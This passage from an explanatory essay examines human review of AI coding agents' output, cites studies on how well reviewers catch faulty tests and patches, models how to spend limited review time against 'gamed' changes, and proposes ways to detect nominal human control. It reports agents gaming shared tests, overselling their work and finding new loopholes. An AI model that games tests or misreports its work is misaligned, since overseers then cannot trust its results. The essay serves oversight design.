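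The company was unusually well suited to AI coding, so its productivity gain may not be typical. But light review is common elsewhere. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined 33,596 agent-written pull requests in popular open-source projects and found no recorded review for 61% of them. Some maintainers may have read the code without leaving a comment.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a smaller difference between human and AI work across 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no trace of AI, and the rate for AI-written ones was typically about 8 percentage points lower. That gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor. Comments per thousand lines fell for both kinds of pull request, so people now seem to examine all code less closely.

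### How well reviewers spot mistakes

A review protects the goal only if the reviewer can tell good work from bad. Direct evidence on this is limited, and none of the experiments below measured how often people catch an agent that has gamed its objective.

The most informative study, *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026), tested whether people can check a measure instead of the code. It gave 86 Python programmers short functions with assertions written by older language models. An assertion is a line of code that states what must be true of a result and raises an error if it isn't. The programmers accepted 74% of the correct assertions but spotted only 49% of the incorrect ones, about what chance would give. Their confidence averaged about 4 out of 5 in both cases, and more experienced programmers did no better.

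One function returned the numbers that two lists have in common, listing each number once. For the lists 1, 1, 2 and 1, 4, the right answer is a single 1, but the faulty assertion gave it as 1, 1. Only 10% of the programmers who saw it noticed the mistake. Programmers took 123 seconds on average to spot a faulty assertion and 97 to wrongly accept one. Written explanations didn't improve accuracy overall, and incomplete explanations made people more confident than no explanation did.

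In this study, an assertion was incorrect if it rejected some correct results. Gaming usually exploits the opposite fault, a test that accepts wrong results. The programmers also rated how completely each assertion described its function. For correct assertions, these ratings correlated only weakly (0.18) with the number of bugs the assertion could catch, so people can't easily see what a test leaves out.

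Knowing that a machine wrote the code may not help reviewers much either. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 32 practitioners as they reviewed human-written code, some of it falsely labelled as AI-generated. The participants looked at the labelled code for up to 60% longer, but their eye movements showed no sign of more thorough inspection. The researchers didn't count the faults participants found.

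*Helpful or Harmful?* (Biolo, Tezza and colleagues, 2026) describes a planned study of security repairs that pass the visible tests but leave the flaw in place. In a pilot with eight doctoral students, two of 16 repairs made by hand were of this kind, compared with none of 16 made with AI help. The pilot was too small to support a conclusion, and its participants repaired code rather than reviewing it.

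Reviewers also disagree with each other. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) describes an earlier study in which five professional developers judged each of 189 machine-made patches. All five agreed on only 62% of them.

AI reviewers can help people check work, but their verdicts aren't enough on their own. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) describes a controlled study in which AI-written reviews helped expert developers find additional minor faults, but not additional serious ones, and saved them no time. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026), Anthropic's Haiku model accepted 28 wrong patches at its high effort setting, although it named the defect in 16 of the reviews. The model may have treated the missing behaviour as something the task description didn't require. An engineer who saw only the verdicts couldn't have corrected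 that interpretation.

Reviewers can't detect some mistakes unless they know what people intended. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes small tests with planted bugs, in which AI reviewers caught from none to all of them, depending on how much specialist knowledge each bug required. One function used the wrong method to estimate rates between known values. In all five reviews, the AI reviewers raised a different concern and declared the code correct. A written requirement naming the method would have given the reviewers something to check the code against.

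### Where to spend limited attention

Suppose agents submit 1,000 changes, of which 20 are gamed. (The rate is invented, though close to the share of SWE-chat sessions with severe overselling.) If people review every change and catch 70% of the gamed ones, they stop 14 and miss 6. If they have time to review only a random tenth, they will see two gamed changes on average and catch 1.4, which leaves 18.6. They also have nearly a one-in-four chance of catching none, so finding no gamed changes in the sample is weak evidence that few were submitted.

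A catch rate of 70% may be optimistic. If reviewers judged changes as accurately as the programmers in Kaufman and colleagues' study judged assertions, a full review would miss about 10 gamed changes and reject about 255 of the 980 honest ones.

Now suppose that 15 of the 20 gamed changes exploit weaknesses in a few shared tests, while the other five each use a different trick. Reviewers could spend the time they would have needed to read 100 changes on those tests instead. If they have a 50% chance of finding and fixing the weaknesses before the agents start, they prevent 7.5 gamed changes on average:

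| How reviewers spend their time | Gamed changes left, on average |
|---|---|
| Read all 1,000 changes | 6 |
| Read a random 100 | 18.6 |
| Read the riskiest 100, if they include half of the gamed changes | 13 |
| Check the shared tests | 12.5 |

The last three rows take the same amount of time. Repairing the tests has the further advantage of carrying over to the next 1,000 changes, while the reading has to start again.

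More generally, let c be the share of changes that people read and d the share of gaming they catch in those changes. Reading changes at random then removes a share c × d of the gaming. If a share s of the gaming depends on the shared tests and people have a probability q of fixing them, checking the tests removes s × q on average. If d is 0.7 and people have time to read a tenth of the changes, c × d is only 0.07, so checking the tests removes more gaming even if s is 0.3 and q is 0.25. But if people can read every change, c × d is 0.7, while checking the tests in the example removes only 0.375. The case for checking the tests first therefore depends on people having limited time to read changes.

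The benefit of fixing tests also depends on whether the gamed changes exploit the same few flaws. If each uses its own trick, fixing a few tests achieves little. Agents may also find new loopholes, as AlphaEvolve did. If half of the blocked changes in the example were gamed another way, 16.25 gamed changes would remain, which is only a little better than reading changes at random. A badly repaired test can also reject legitimate changes.

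Tests miss some problems. In *Agentic Program Repair from Test Failures at Scale* (2025), engineers judged 187 of 244 agent-written patches unacceptable. A patch can fix a failing test and still rely on an outdated library or make unwanted stylistic changes. The average number of gamed changes is also a poor guide to risk when a single one could expose customers' money. People should read changes to payments and permissions even if the tests look sound.

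A sensible team would combine these methods by checking the objective and shared tests first, then reading the riskiest changes and reviewing a small random sample to find what the other checks miss. Agents can draft some of the measures. In *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation Using an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), developers edited machine-written rubrics for judging patches. None of the drafts needed a complete rewrite, but the developers had to remove factual errors from nine of them and broaden others that accepted only fixes similar to the original.

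### Who sets priorities in practice

People can stop reading most changes and still decide what the agents work on. OpenAI says its own research works this way, with people still setting the priorities (*Research acceleration*, 2026). Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude leads 26% of its AI research work under human supervision.

Both statements are self-reported, and Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings behind its figure. The two companies also describe different things. A model could lead a project by choosing each experiment while people choose the question, so Anthropic's figure is compatible with human control of priorities but doesn't establish it. A manager who approves every project a model proposes still formally sets the priorities. Outsiders would need to know how often she rejects or changes a proposal to judge her influence.

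Davis and colleagues offer modest evidence that people still contribute the larger ideas. They gave an agent a procedure for improving the engineering models and checks that governed its work, and repeatedly prompted it to look for gaps. They report that it "reliably proposes local refinements but rarely major changes". This is their impression from one project, without counts, and asking about gaps may encourage small answers. The evidence also concerns the controls around the software, not the software's purpose.

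The timing of human review also matters. In SAGA's co-pilot mode, scientists review the measures in every cycle, but the person in charge of an unsupervised run of Grabowski's tool sees the decisions only afterwards. If she finds a bad decision after a day of work at DocAble's pace, as many as 200 commits may depend on it. She can still reverse the decision, but those commits give her a strong incentive to leave it in place.

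### How to tell when control has become nominal

Human control is nominal when people still give their approval but their decisions no longer depend on whether the work serves the goal. The off-switch game suggests how to measure this. The robot gains from deferring only if the person is more likely to block a bad action than a good one. For reviewers, the equivalent is

D = P(reject | bad work) − P(reject | good work).

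In Kaufman and colleagues' study, programmers rejected 49% of incorrect assertions and 26% of correct ones, so D, the difference between the two rates, was 23 percentage points. If D is close to zero, approval provides almost no information about whether the work is correct, no matter how many people sign off. A low rejection rate alone doesn't show that D is close to zero, because the agents may be doing good work.

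A company can estimate D by secretly adding known bad changes to the review queue and removing them before release. It should do the same with weakened tests and altered goals, since those affect much more of the work. For instance, someone could change the shop's specification to count the 30 days from the order date, then see whether the owner approves the change. The planted cases have to resemble real ones, or reviewers will learn to recognise them.

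The company could also measure comprehension by asking the person who approved a change to predict, without the agent's summary, what the program will now do in a particular case. If an owner can't say when a customer with a late parcel loses the right to a refund, she doesn't control the return policy, even if she signed it.

Teams can look for other warning signs by tracking how many goals people propose themselves, how often they amend the ones that agents draft, and how long they spend on each decision relative to its size. They can also order an agent to stop, then measure how much it does before it complies and how much later work they would have to undo. A growing backlog of decisions is a warning too, because people under pressure to clear it may approve work they haven't read.

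No agreed thresholds exist for any of these measures. A team should choose its own before it falls behind, when it has less reason to excuse a bad result. For example, it could slow its agents whenever fewer than 30% of pull requests get a written human comment. The company that He and colleagues studied would have fallen below that threshold as the share dropped from 39% to 21%, while its count of merged pull requests was still rising towards the target.
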